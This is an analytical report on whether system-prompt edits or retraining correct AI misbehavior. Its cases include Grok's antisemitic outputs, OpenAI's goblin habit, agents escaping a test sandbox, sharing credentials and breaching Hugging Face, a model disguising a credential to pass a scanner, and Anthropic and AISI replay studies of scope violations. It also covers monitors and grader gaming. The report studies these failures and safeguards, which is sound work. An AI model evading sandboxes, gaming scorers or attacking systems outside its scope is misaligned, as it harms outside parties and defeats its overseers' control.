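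The July failure was worse. Over the July 4 weekend, xAI updated Grok's published prompt with an instruction not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". On July 8, Grok praised Adolf Hitler, repeated an antisemitic meme about Jewish surnames and called itself "MechaHitler". According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), Grok sometimes brought up Nazis without being prompted to.

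xAI then gave an unusually detailed account of its testing and of the cause, and *Groks instructies* reproduces xAI's statement. Before connecting a new model to @grok, the company first tests the model by itself. It then connects the model to the bot and tests the whole system, including the specialized system prompt and tools, against a range of personas found on X. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, a software update in another part of the system began appending an old set of instructions to what the bot received. The update was live for 16 hours, until xAI switched the bot off the following afternoon.

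xAI ran ablations, experiments that remove parts of a system to see which ones matter, and identified three lines as the cause. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another instructed it to understand the tone of a post and reflect it in its response, and the third to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging. xAI concluded that these lines had made the bot put engagement ahead of its values and reinforce whatever was already in a thread, including hate speech. The company deleted all the appended instructions, retested the system, including on simulations of the posts and threads that had set off the behavior, and added monitoring and pre-release checks. xAI wrote that the update was "independent of the underlying language model that powers @grok".

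On this account, xAI tested the model with its real prompt and tools, as a claim about a specific configuration requires, and then accidentally ran a different configuration for 16 hours. The tests may have been sound for the configuration they covered. xAI also reported that no other service using a Grok model had the problem, as one would expect if the appended lines triggered it.

The model's response to those lines is harder to attribute to the prompt alone. None of them is an instruction to praise Hitler, and "reply like a human" could appear in the prompt of almost any social media bot. *Grok 4* (Willison, 2025) includes an objection from Ian Bicking that a tweak to the prompt can't push other companies' models into Nazism. On this view, Grok's response indicates looser safety training at xAI. Bicking doesn't test the claim about other models, but a researcher could do so by giving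 them the same three lines and the same threads. Musk's explanation was also partly about the model. He wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please, traits that deleting the three lines would not have changed.

Other edits made it hard for outsiders to identify the cause. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that xAI removed the "politically incorrect" instruction on July 8, the same day it took the bot down. Willison first guessed that this published instruction had caused the problem, but xAI blamed lines that had never appeared in its published prompts. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that the next published prompt again allowed politically incorrect claims, as long as empirical evidence supported them. xAI evidently trusted its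 diagnosis enough to restore a similar instruction.

xAI had published no safety conclusion about the model that it could revise. Members of Congress tried to find out what its private tests had shown. In the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), from Senator Hickenlooper's office, they asked whether xAI had departed from its usual process before the May and July updates, and whether its pre-release evaluations had shown any warning signs.

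### Grok 4 and Musk's opinions

xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, the day after it took the bot down. It did so without a system card, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, points out. Users quickly found that the new model sometimes looked up Musk's views before giving its own. Asked for a one-word answer on whether it supported Israel or Palestine, it searched X for Musk's posts on the conflict. Nothing in the system prompt told it to do this. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) notes that the prompt actually asked for sources representing all sides of a contentious topic. The wording of the question mattered too. When users asked whom "one" should support, the model gave a longer answer drawing on a range of sources.

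xAI's explanation was that the model reasoned that, as an AI, it had no opinion, and then searched for what xAI or Musk had said so that it could align itself with the company. A related problem arose when users asked for its surname. Having none, it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme.

By July 15, xAI had added two instructions to address both problems (quoted in Willison, 2025). In the first, it told Grok to base its responses on "independent analysis" and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. In the second, it told Grok to distrust outside sources and avoid searching when a question concerned its own identity or preferences. xAI later added "even when asked" to the second instruction, presumably because the original wording had left a gap. The company said it would keep monitoring and make further adjustments, but its announcement included no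 failure rates.

These fixes added text to the prompt, and xAI did not treat them as final. It wrote in a comment in the edited prompt that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". Within a week, xAI had blamed one failure on stray instructions and traced another to the model. These explanations fit the edits, since deleting text had stopped the first failure, while the second had appeared without any instruction to cause it.

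xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card*, published in August 2025, describes explicit instructions in the system prompt as the "primary safeguard" against traits such as deception and political bias. With the instructions in place, Grok 4 lied on 43% of the questions in MASK, a test that pressures a model to make statements it does not believe. It also scored 0.36 on an internal measure of political bias that runs from 0 (none) to 1 (significant). xAI wrote that the instructions "sharply" reduced deception and bias but gave no figures without them, so a reader can't work out how much they contributed or how the model would behave if a customer left them out. xAI's overall rating, a low risk of malicious use and loss of control, applied to the model "with these mitigations", so it covers that configuration rather than the model alone.

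xAI's own rules permitted a 43% lying rate. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that the company required only a rate below 50% on the MASK benchmark before deployment and calls this threshold nearly meaningless.

For its next version xAI moved the correction into training. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that training for honesty reduced lying and that similar training reduced sycophancy. Yet under its production prompt, Grok 4.1 did worse on both measures than Grok 4 had:

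| Measure | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 with reasoning | Grok 4.1 without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying on MASK | 43% | 49% | 46% |
| Sycophancy | 7% | 19% | 23% |

The two models differ in other ways, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of prompts versus training. The new training may well have made Grok 4.1 behave better than it otherwise would have. Still, a fix in the weights did not automatically match what the earlier model achieved with instructions in its prompt. xAI has continued to correct behavior through training. According to its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), it uses another language model to judge how severe an undesirable behavior is during training and lowers the reward accordingly.

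### How far prompt edits moved Grok's politics

The New York Times tested how xAI's prompt edits affected Grok by asking it 41 political questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, through the API under the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes Grok's responses when asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Under the May 16 prompt, Grok declined to answer without neutral statistics. Under the July 6 prompt, which encouraged politically incorrect claims, it answered that the evidence pointed to the left.

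According to a passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025), Grok's answers had moved right by July 11 on more than half of the questions, particularly those about government and the economy. They had moved left on about a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. There were 41 questions, so at least 21 answers moved right, about 14 moved left, and no more than about six stayed the same.

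Musk had publicly complained that Grok was too "woke" and promised to fix it. A few sentences in the prompt changed most of its answers on these subjects, but not all in the direction he wanted. Anyone who edits a prompt to change one kind of answer should therefore check the others. The Times also tested a business version without these editorial instructions, and its answers were much more neutral, similar to those from ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. This suggests that most of the slant came from the prompts rather than the model's default behavior.

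The method isolates the effect of the prompt only if the weights stayed the same during the period, but xAI replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 partway through. The bot on X also reads threads and searches for posts, so its answers could differ from those the reporters got through the API.

### OpenAI's goblins

The third case is the best documented and the least serious. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. The company checked its responses for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's responses had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the habit had not shown up as a drop in any evaluation score and did not look alarming at that point.

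Mentions of the creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that they were concentrated in responses using "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could pick. Each personality worked by adding a system prompt. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so these mentions were about 78 times as frequent per response under that prompt as elsewhere ((66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 78). The passages of the prompt that OpenAI has published ask for playful language and an appreciation of the world's strangeness, but do not mention goblins.

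The cause was a reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this signal scored responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other responses to the same task. OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but as mentions rose under that prompt during training, they rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without it. The rate without the prompt was still much lower because it had started lower.

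OpenAI suspects a feedback loop in which rewarded responses contained the model's tic of mentioning creatures, the model produced more such responses, and some of its responses then became examples for supervised fine-tuning, a stage of training in which a model learns to imitate selected answers. A search of that data for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It also found mentions of frogs, but most of those were legitimate.

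OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of the creatures dropped in the reasoning version of GPT-5.4. But GPT-5.5, which never had the Nerdy personality, mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4 had, even with GPT-5.4's Nerdy responses excluded. The prompt was therefore not the whole problem. Removing it took away the condition that brought out the habit most strongly, but left the habit in the data used to train the next model.

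OpenAI had deleted the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. Employees who tried the model in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, immediately noticed its references to goblins. The company then added an instruction to Codex's developer prompt, which holds the agent's standing instructions. The added text, quoted by Willison (2026), begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" and makes an exception for creatures clearly relevant to the user's query.

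This additive fix is a very clear example of a mask. OpenAI knows that the tendency is in the weights and roughly how it got there, and has published a short command for users who want the behavior back. The command copies Codex's instructions, deletes any line containing the word "goblins", and starts Codex with the rest. OpenAI did not report how often GPT-5.5 mentions goblins in Codex with and without the line, but anyone with the program can run both versions and count the mentions.

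OpenAI also found that reinforcement learning does not guarantee that a habit rewarded only under one optional personality will stay confined to that personality. A test of the default configuration run before the Nerdy training would therefore have been out of date afterwards, even though nobody had meant to change the default.

The model's habit of mentioning goblins in metaphors was harmless, which limits the comparison with dangerous behavior. It was easy to find because it consisted of a few unusual words that a text search could count across millions of responses. A tendency to skip a required approval would be rarer, harder to recognize and much more harmful if missed. OpenAI could also leave the goblin habit in the model and tell people how to bring it back, because it did no damage. The case shows how a habit can spread from one prompt to others and remain in the model when an instruction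 suppresses it, but not how often harmful habits do the same. OpenAI had made no safety claim about goblins that it would need to withdraw, though it says the investigation produced new tools for auditing models' behavior.

### What developers' own accounts leave out

Developers decide what to publish about their own failures, and outsiders have often had to fill the gaps. The GPT-4o prompts became public because someone extracted them. After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, but the published set lacked the lines it blamed in July. Willison, in *14 posts tagged "grok"*, blames manual updates for the omission and recommends automating them. OpenAI had openly released Codex's instructions, and it published its explanation about goblins the day after Willison quoted the line mentioning them. Gizmodo's *'Never Talk About Goblins'* also covered the "weirdly emphatic" rule.

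The cases that become public are the conspicuous ones. During the GPT-4o episode, Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, said people were talking about sycophancy only because the model was so bad at being sycophantic. A more subtly sycophantic model might have stayed in use for months. Failed prompt edits may also be underrepresented, since a developer who sees no improvement and retrains the model has little reason to announce the attempt. The few published cases are therefore not enough to calculate a success rate for prompt-level fixes.

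The published accounts also lack controls. Neither company has reported how often the unwanted behavior occurred under the old and new prompts on the same set of tasks, with everything else held fixed. OpenAI began replacing GPT-4o's weights within about a day of editing its prompt, so there was little time to measure the edit's effect on its own in ordinary use. xAI presumably controlled its ablations, but it published the prompt lines it blamed without the number of trials or the failure rate for each. At about the same time, it took the bot offline, rebuilt the surrounding code and replaced the model. For the agent incidents of 2026, developers and outside researchers reran some of the failed tasks with altered prompts, which provides part of the missing comparison.

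## OpenAI's tests with research prompts and production prompts

In the summer of 2026, after its models had broken into another company's systems during a test, OpenAI compared how often a model misbehaved on the same tasks under two setups.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using the ExploitGym benchmark to measure how well its models could find and exploit flaws in software. Agents running on two of these models escaped their isolated test environment and reached the internet. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on July 19, connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and disclosed it on July 21. Two researchers from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research then examined the agents'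 transcripts at OpenAI's offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 700 agents joined the attack. OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately, but they found a way to leave one another messages. About 95% of those involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use.

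Some ExploitGym tasks are probably impossible to solve in the intended way, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat by fooling the scoring program. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. OpenAI had run the test without the safeguards it puts on its products, including their system prompts, to measure the most the models could do.

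### A drop of more than a hundredfold

After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of how often a model compromises infrastructure outside the scope of its task while working on ExploitGym. In its technical report of August 26, OpenAI writes that this propensity "can drop over 100x" with ChatGPT's production harness and system prompt. Elsewhere in the report, it writes that in preliminary experiments with Codex's production harness and system prompt, the propensity can fall to less than one percent of its baseline, which is the model's behavior under the "lightweight, generic system prompts" that OpenAI uses to evaluate research models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), posted the same day, repeats the ChatGPT result without calling the experiments preliminary.

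ChatGPT and Codex are different products. OpenAI may have tested both and found similar drops, or it may have named the wrong product in one passage. The wording "can drop" is also consistent with a smaller drop in some conditions.

Neither passage includes the rate of compromise before or after the change, the number of runs, or the models tested. OpenAI probably measured the drop in GPT-5.6 Sol or some other model, rather than in the internal model that did most of the damage. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running on July 20, had locked down the internal model family's weights by July 23, and stopped all use of the main model on July 25. When Wijk and colleagues arrived on July 29, they could not query it, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not either. If OpenAI tested only other models, there is no measurement of whether the production prompt would have restrained the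 internal model, which OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent.

A ratio is hard to use without a baseline, so the table below uses three invented baselines. The third column applies the earlier 3/*n* rule. The last column gives the chance that at least one of 10,000 runs ends in a compromise, which is 1 − (1 − *p*)^10,000 for a rate of *p* per run.

| Invented baseline | Rate after a hundredfold drop | Clean runs needed to show it | Chance of at least one compromise in 10,000 runs |
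|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5% | 600 | nearly 100% |
| 5% | 0.05% | 6,000 | 99% |
| 0.5% | 0.005% | 60,000 | 39% |

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July experiments, so even a very low rate per run could have produced a compromise somewhere. The formula also assumes that the runs are independent, but in July they were not. One agent found working credentials for Hugging Face and posted them where the others could read them. When the attack began, 533 agents were already active on the message board, and more than 90% of them quickly joined in. When one failure can set off hundreds more, cutting the rate of first failures a hundredfold may reduce the damage by much less. OpenAI does not report whether the agents in its new evaluation could communicate.

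A different test gives a rough idea of what the baseline might be. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found five leading models tried to cheat on its cybersecurity evaluations at rates of 8% to 14%. About half of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating runs attacked a system other than the intended target. That implies that roughly 4% to 7% of Sol's runs did so, and a hundredth of that would be one run in about 1,400 to 2,500. The institute counted attempts, many of which may have failed, and it calls its counts a lower bound.

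### Separating the prompt from the harness

OpenAI changed the prompt and the harness together, so the figure does not show how much either contributed. The Codex prompt encourages the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions, and an instruction like that could have a large effect. But a harness determines which tools a model has, when it must ask for approval, and sometimes how long it can keep working.

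In July, OpenAI let some agents generate far more reasoning text than its products allow, and agents with higher limits were more likely to end up on the message board. If the production setup also used a production limit, part of the drop may have come from agents stopping sooner. OpenAI could separate the effects of the prompt and the harness by testing each prompt with each harness under the same limit. Anthropic came closer to isolating the prompt's effect when it reran its own incidents with a reminder about scope added to the instructions.

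The July agents already had instructions that ruled out what they did. Wijk and colleagues found that the task text directed each agent to use a specific flaw in the target software and warned that any other approach would fail. The agents discussed this rule at length and put enormous effort into getting around it. Many also recognized that Hugging Face was off limits, and one wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

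These agents had already recognized the limit, so a production prompt could have stopped them only by making them give it more weight. A standing rule about conduct may do this better than a condition for passing a test. It is hard to say more because OpenAI has not published the research prompt. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out the omission and suggests that OpenAI may not see changes to the prompt as an important security measure. OpenAI did not respond to Forlini's question about it.

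### What the figure means for OpenAI's products

OpenAI uses the figure to argue that its products are much safer than the July test suggests. On the correction reading, this argument is reasonable. ChatGPT and Codex customers use the model with a production prompt and harness, so a measurement under those conditions is more relevant to them than one under a research prompt they will never encounter. If the figure is accurate, production instructions and the software around them greatly reduce one of the most serious kinds of misbehavior that a developer has reported.

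The prompt is also only one of several layers of protection. OpenAI found that the classifiers on its products would have flagged the ExploitGym work as high-risk. In preliminary experiments, a second model that reviews risky actions in Codex would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it was tested on. OpenAI also says its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, similarly calls the incident a systems problem more than an alignment problem.

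OpenAI got these results by applying safeguards to an incident it had already studied. It improved its monitoring specifically to catch the kinds of behavior that occurred in July, so the monitors would probably do less well on a new kind of failure. Wijk and colleagues did not check the hundredfold figure or the other results. The effectiveness of safeguards was outside the scope they had agreed with OpenAI, and they did not see the company's report before publication. They did think the cybersecurity classifiers would likely have blocked many of the agents' actions.

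A system prompt also protects only the settings that include it. The incident happened inside OpenAI, where researchers ran a highly capable model with a light prompt and reduced safeguards. Developers have good reasons to test models this way, since a test of the limits of a model's abilities would be misleading if the model kept declining to try. But the production prompt is then missing from some of the settings where the most capable models first run.

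### What it means under other prompts

The same figure makes it harder to generalize from a test. As in the earlier example, 1,000 clean runs under a production setup give an upper bound of about 0.3% on the rate of compromise. If the rate under a light research prompt is a hundred times higher, it could be as high as about 30%. Many API customers' prompts may be closer to OpenAI's generic research prompts than to the detailed instructions in Codex.

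This is the strongest support so far for the masking reading. The light prompt is also hard to dismiss as unreasonable, since OpenAI's own researchers chose it for routine work. A high failure rate under that prompt would therefore falsify the strict model claim, even if the model does well in ChatGPT.

A developer can generalize more safely from the light prompt to the production prompt than the reverse. If the light prompt makes compromise a hundred times more common, the rate measured under it is a very cautious upper bound on the product's rate. That bound fails if the production instructions make a model worse, as the appended instructions did in Grok's case, so a developer would need to test both prompts.

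The incident is weaker evidence about earlier alignment conclusions than the figure is. The main model was a research prototype, so there was no release judgment for the incident to overturn. GPT-5.6 Sol, however, is a product, and some of its agents reproduced part of the attack and copied private data into a public dataset. Wijk and colleagues worked with 122 transcripts from Sol agents that had apparently encountered the message board. They do not report how many Sol agents OpenAI launched, so readers cannot calculate how often Sol misbehaved even under the light prompt.

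### What OpenAI changed in training

OpenAI did not treat its production prompt as the remedy. It reviewed the main model's training and found that reinforcement learning had sometimes rewarded the same kinds of behavior. In one task, an agent was supposed to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it found a way to reach the original, copied it, and earned a high reward. As training runs that contributed to the model progressed, agents probed their surroundings more often, and the more serious forms of unauthorized communication became more common.

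Impossible tasks made this worse, because an agent that had learned to keep trying no matter what had no acceptable way to finish them. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

OpenAI's diagnosis therefore fits the masking reading well, at least for the internal model.

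OpenAI's response was largely aimed at changing the models' weights. The company is expanding its use of graders that assess how a model completed a task as well as whether it succeeded, and that reward the model for recognizing a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. It is building some training environments that teach models to distrust unauthorized instructions from other agents, and others that teach them to keep to their original task and permissions during long work, even after they encounter exposed credentials or persuasive agents. OpenAI also plans to test the alignment of models it uses only internally, and to set thresholds of misbehavior at which it will intervene in a training run.

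OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the journalist Alex Heath that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", in remarks quoted by Mowshowitz. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that OpenAI delayed the release of its Astra model while it re-evaluated its safety practices. OpenAI would have had little reason to accept these delays if it had thought a better prompt was enough.

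OpenAI's August publications do not include a test of the retrained models. The obvious test would be to run them on the new evaluation under the light prompt. A drop in the rate of compromise there too would be evidence that training had weakened the tendency itself.

### The model that worked for too long

On July 20, the day before it disclosed the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI described an earlier problem with an internal model built to work on its own for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous geometry problem, and a limited group of employees was using it under monitoring. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that the model behaved in ways the company's existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured.

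In one case, OpenAI instructed the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The model instead followed the benchmark's instructions for participants, which were to submit results publicly on GitHub. It spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions on its test environment and then posted the results. Earlier models had given up when they met such restrictions. In another case, the model disguised a credential to get it past a security scanner and told the user it was doing so.

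OpenAI paused access to the model. It built new evaluations from the failures, added a monitor that reviews a whole run instead of one action at a time, and made long sessions easier for users to inspect. It also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs. After training on this skill, the model "remained aligned through longer rollouts" (a rollout is a single run on a task). OpenAI gives no figures for the effect.

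This finding limits what a developer can infer from a successful prompt. The rate of misbehavior depends on both the prompt and how long the model has been working, so an instruction that prevents most misbehavior in the first ten minutes may prevent much less after two days. Many of the July agents ran for days, and their transcripts often reached millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. OpenAI has not reported how long the runs behind its hundredfold figure lasted.

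The finding also supports part of the correction reading. Training made the model better at acting on its instructions, as expected if responsiveness to instructions is itself a disposition of the model. A weight-level fix can therefore make prompt-level fixes more reliable, so a developer who relies on prompts has a reason to keep training the model to act on them.

Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. In one of these, the model tried to access other employees' computing resources without a good reason. OpenAI notes that a replayed run does not always reproduce the misaligned action, partly because of randomness. OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of the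 safeguards in the several weeks since it began restoring access.

Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for pausing the model but doubted that forgetting was the main problem. "Goals are trumping instructions," he wrote. He had hoped to learn that the new system rarely attempted misaligned actions, but OpenAI mostly reported catching more of them. He supports monitoring as one of several layers of defense, but only for a model that is already plausibly aligned.

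The published examples give his objection some support. A model that explains to the user how it is getting past a scanner has not obviously forgotten the scanner. The July agents that wrote that Hugging Face was out of scope, and attacked it anyway, had not forgotten the restriction either. Other cases are less clear. In one, an agent paused because it had no authorization to run code on Hugging Face's systems, then continued when another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as permission. OpenAI describes the first agent as having forgotten its initial qualms, but it may have accepted a convenient excuse.

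Researchers could help separate the two explanations by repeating the relevant instruction just before the point at which a model tends to break it. Misbehavior should fall sharply if the model had lost track of the instruction, so a similar rate of misbehavior would mean that forgetting was not the main cause.

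## Replaying failed runs with added instructions

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports the results of a test of this kind on the company's own incidents. Researchers repeated a rule just before the point where a model had broken it, and also a few turns earlier. The paper also describes what happened when they corrected the model's understanding of its situation, told it that it had no authorization, or gave it permission to quit.

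### How a replay works

An agent's harness keeps a transcript of the instructions, the model's written reasoning, its actions and the results its tools return. The model chooses each action by reading this transcript. Researchers can cut the transcript just before a bad action, add or change some text, and let the model continue from there with the same weights. Because the model picks its words partly at random, they do this many times and count how often it takes the bad action.

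Anthropic replayed some cases for a single turn and others for several. In the longer replays, a second Claude model simulated the tool results, so nothing the agent did reached a real system. Another language model graded the outcomes.

Replays of the unedited transcript serve as the control, and they can also show whether the original behavior was typical. In one incident, the model recognized the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped. When researchers reran the transcript from that point, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays, so its good behavior in the original run may have been luck.

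### The incidents

In July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. None of the prompts listed which systems were in scope. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, and an unreleased research model broke into a stranger's system after its own target shut down. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to end its task, but another configuration error prevented it. Anthropic has studied only the first three in depth.

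### A reminder that wears off

Researchers replayed failed Mythos 5 runs with a user message inserted near the points where the model had taken harmful actions, reminding it to use only the systems named in its task. When this reminder was the last thing in the transcript, the model stopped immediately in 90% of replays. That rate fell to 55% when one of the model's own turns followed the reminder, 45% with two turns, and 40% with three. Without a reminder, the model never stopped.

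These results make simple forgetting an unlikely explanation. OpenAI found that its models lost track of instructions over very long runs, but three turns is a short distance, and the reminder was still in the text the model was reading. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model carries on mainly because it has already started. Anthropic saw the same pattern in the other two incidents.

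The 40% figure needs careful reading, however, because the turns after the reminder appear to come from the original run, which had no reminder. The edited transcript therefore shows the model receiving a rule and then breaking it three times. The model may continue because it infers from those turns that the rule doesn't matter. In a live run, nine times out of ten, it would have stopped as soon as it read the reminder. A cleaner experiment would insert the reminder early and let the model write all the later turns.

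A system prompt comes at the beginning of a transcript, and Mythos 5's run contained almost 1,900 actions. If rules lose force with distance, a rule placed there would have been weak by the time it was needed. But it would also have been present before the model committed to any plan, and developers train models to give system prompts more weight than ordinary user messages. The replays do not show which effect is larger. Anthropic's later simulations provide some evidence, because their tasks stated a scope from the start and Mythos 5 still took severely harmful actions in most of them.

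Giving the model better evidence about its situation did very little to change its actions. Researchers edited the tool results to include signs of the real internet, such as genuine certificate information. At the turn where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, it said the target might be real in about 88% of replays with these edits, up from about 11% without them. The share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%.

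Mythos 5 did abandon its original route in every replay after researchers made a blunter edit, adding a line to a tool result stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. In 22% of these replays, however, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package. That is reasonable if one exists, but Mythos 5 had already mistaken the real internet for a simulation once, so the search could easily have led it to another real system.

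### Authorization and permission to quit

When researchers paused its transcript and asked, Opus 4.7 recognized 89% of the time that it had reached a real company. It also answered 75% of the time that it had authorization, apparently assuming that the company had an arrangement with the exercise's organizers.

In replays of the unedited transcript, Opus 4.7 acted against the real system about 69% of the time. The rate was almost unchanged, at about 67%, when researchers added a registration record showing a long-established business. A banner on the company's system saying access was not permitted reduced the rate to about 23%. Most of the remaining activity was reading pages or data, and the share of replays with more intrusive actions fell from 20.8% to 2.1%. When researchers put a more forceful note from the operator in the user turn, the model did not act against the system in any replay.

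Anthropic does not give the number of replays, but the published percentages are all consistent with 48 per condition. If that is correct, the result for the operator's note is 0 out of 48, and the earlier rule gives a 95% upper bound of about 6%.

The research model had no acceptable way to stop when the harness shut down its target after 24 hours, leaving it with a task it could not finish. Researchers changed its instructions to say that it could end the task with a command, without penalty, if a fault in the environment had made the task impossible and it gave a valid justification. The model quit within four turns in every replay that started when it discovered its target was gone. It quit within ten turns in 40% of the replays that started later, when it was debating whether the internet it had found was real.

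Permission to quit helps only if the command for quitting works. In the Opus 4.6 incident, the model tried to stop, but the command it had for stopping did not work. The fix therefore has to cover both the prompt and the harness, and a test of the wording alone would not show whether the command works.

### Information, authorization and momentum

These edits worked to different degrees because the models had failed for different reasons, so a successful edit supports different conclusions about each model.

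The false statement in Anthropic's prompts explains Mythos 5's conduct poorly. If it explained the conduct well, that would favor the correction reading, because the tester would share the blame and could remove the cause by correcting the statement. But when researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the tool results from the incident, one at a time, the copies judged 79% of them to be from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labeled only about 1% of them that way. It could recognize the evidence but read it differently once it had a plan to protect.

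The correction reading fits Opus 4.7 much better. An outsider often can't tell whether a company has agreed to a test, so an operator has to tell the model, and Opus 4.7 acted on that information when it was given. But its default behavior was still bad. It questioned whether it had permission in only 1.5% of replays, and when researchers asked who had granted permission, it conceded every time that nobody had. Without an operator's note, the model is still likely to assume it may test anything it can reach.

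Momentum is the best evidence for the masking interpretation. Mythos 5 could follow the reminder, and did so 90% of the time when it came last, but the model's tendency to finish the job returned after very little further activity. A developer who tested the reminder only in the last position would conclude that it nearly solved the problem.

The research model took the exit when it had one, which suggests that it was pursuing the target partly because it had no alternative. But it took the exit less often the longer it had spent investigating the internet. When researchers instead gave it unambiguous evidence that the systems were real, it attacked none of them, but then always looked for other targets that might be simulated.

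### The AI Security Institute's replays

AISI had its own incident in July 2026 while testing models' hacking ability. It had deliberately turned on internet access and turned off the developers' safeguards. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* reports 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The code was not accepted, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI acknowledged that its test design had partly enabled the behavior. Willison thought the attacks "entirely unsurprising" under those conditions.

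In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed that run for AISI. They used compaction, in which a harness replaces a long transcript with a summary so that the model can keep working. They produced a summary at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the code, and replaced misleading terms such as "personas" with neutral ones. They then applied up to 16 more edits. Some removed details that the model had cited as signs of a simulation. Others added that the maintainer's account was outside the authorized targets and that the attack would have consequences for real people. The model could then continue for up to 50 turns with simulated tools.

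With all 16 edits in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in 25 out of 25 replays, which is compatible with a true stopping rate of up to about 11%. Yet when the researchers asked it directly, about four edits were enough for it to answer, more often than not, that the attack was out of scope and would do harm. Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that doing so would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the question, and it was clear in just three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

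The researchers then added a section to the summary directly ordering Mythos 5 not to attack the maintainer and to undo anything already done. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 replays (12%). With so few replays, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%, but the order clearly helped.

One of the 16 earlier edits had already placed the maintainer out of scope, so the order added only an instruction about what to do given that fact. This fits a recommendation in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that testers write boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). All four of Anthropic's incidents began with a claim about the environment. Once the model found a working connection, the claim was false and gave no guidance about whether to use it.

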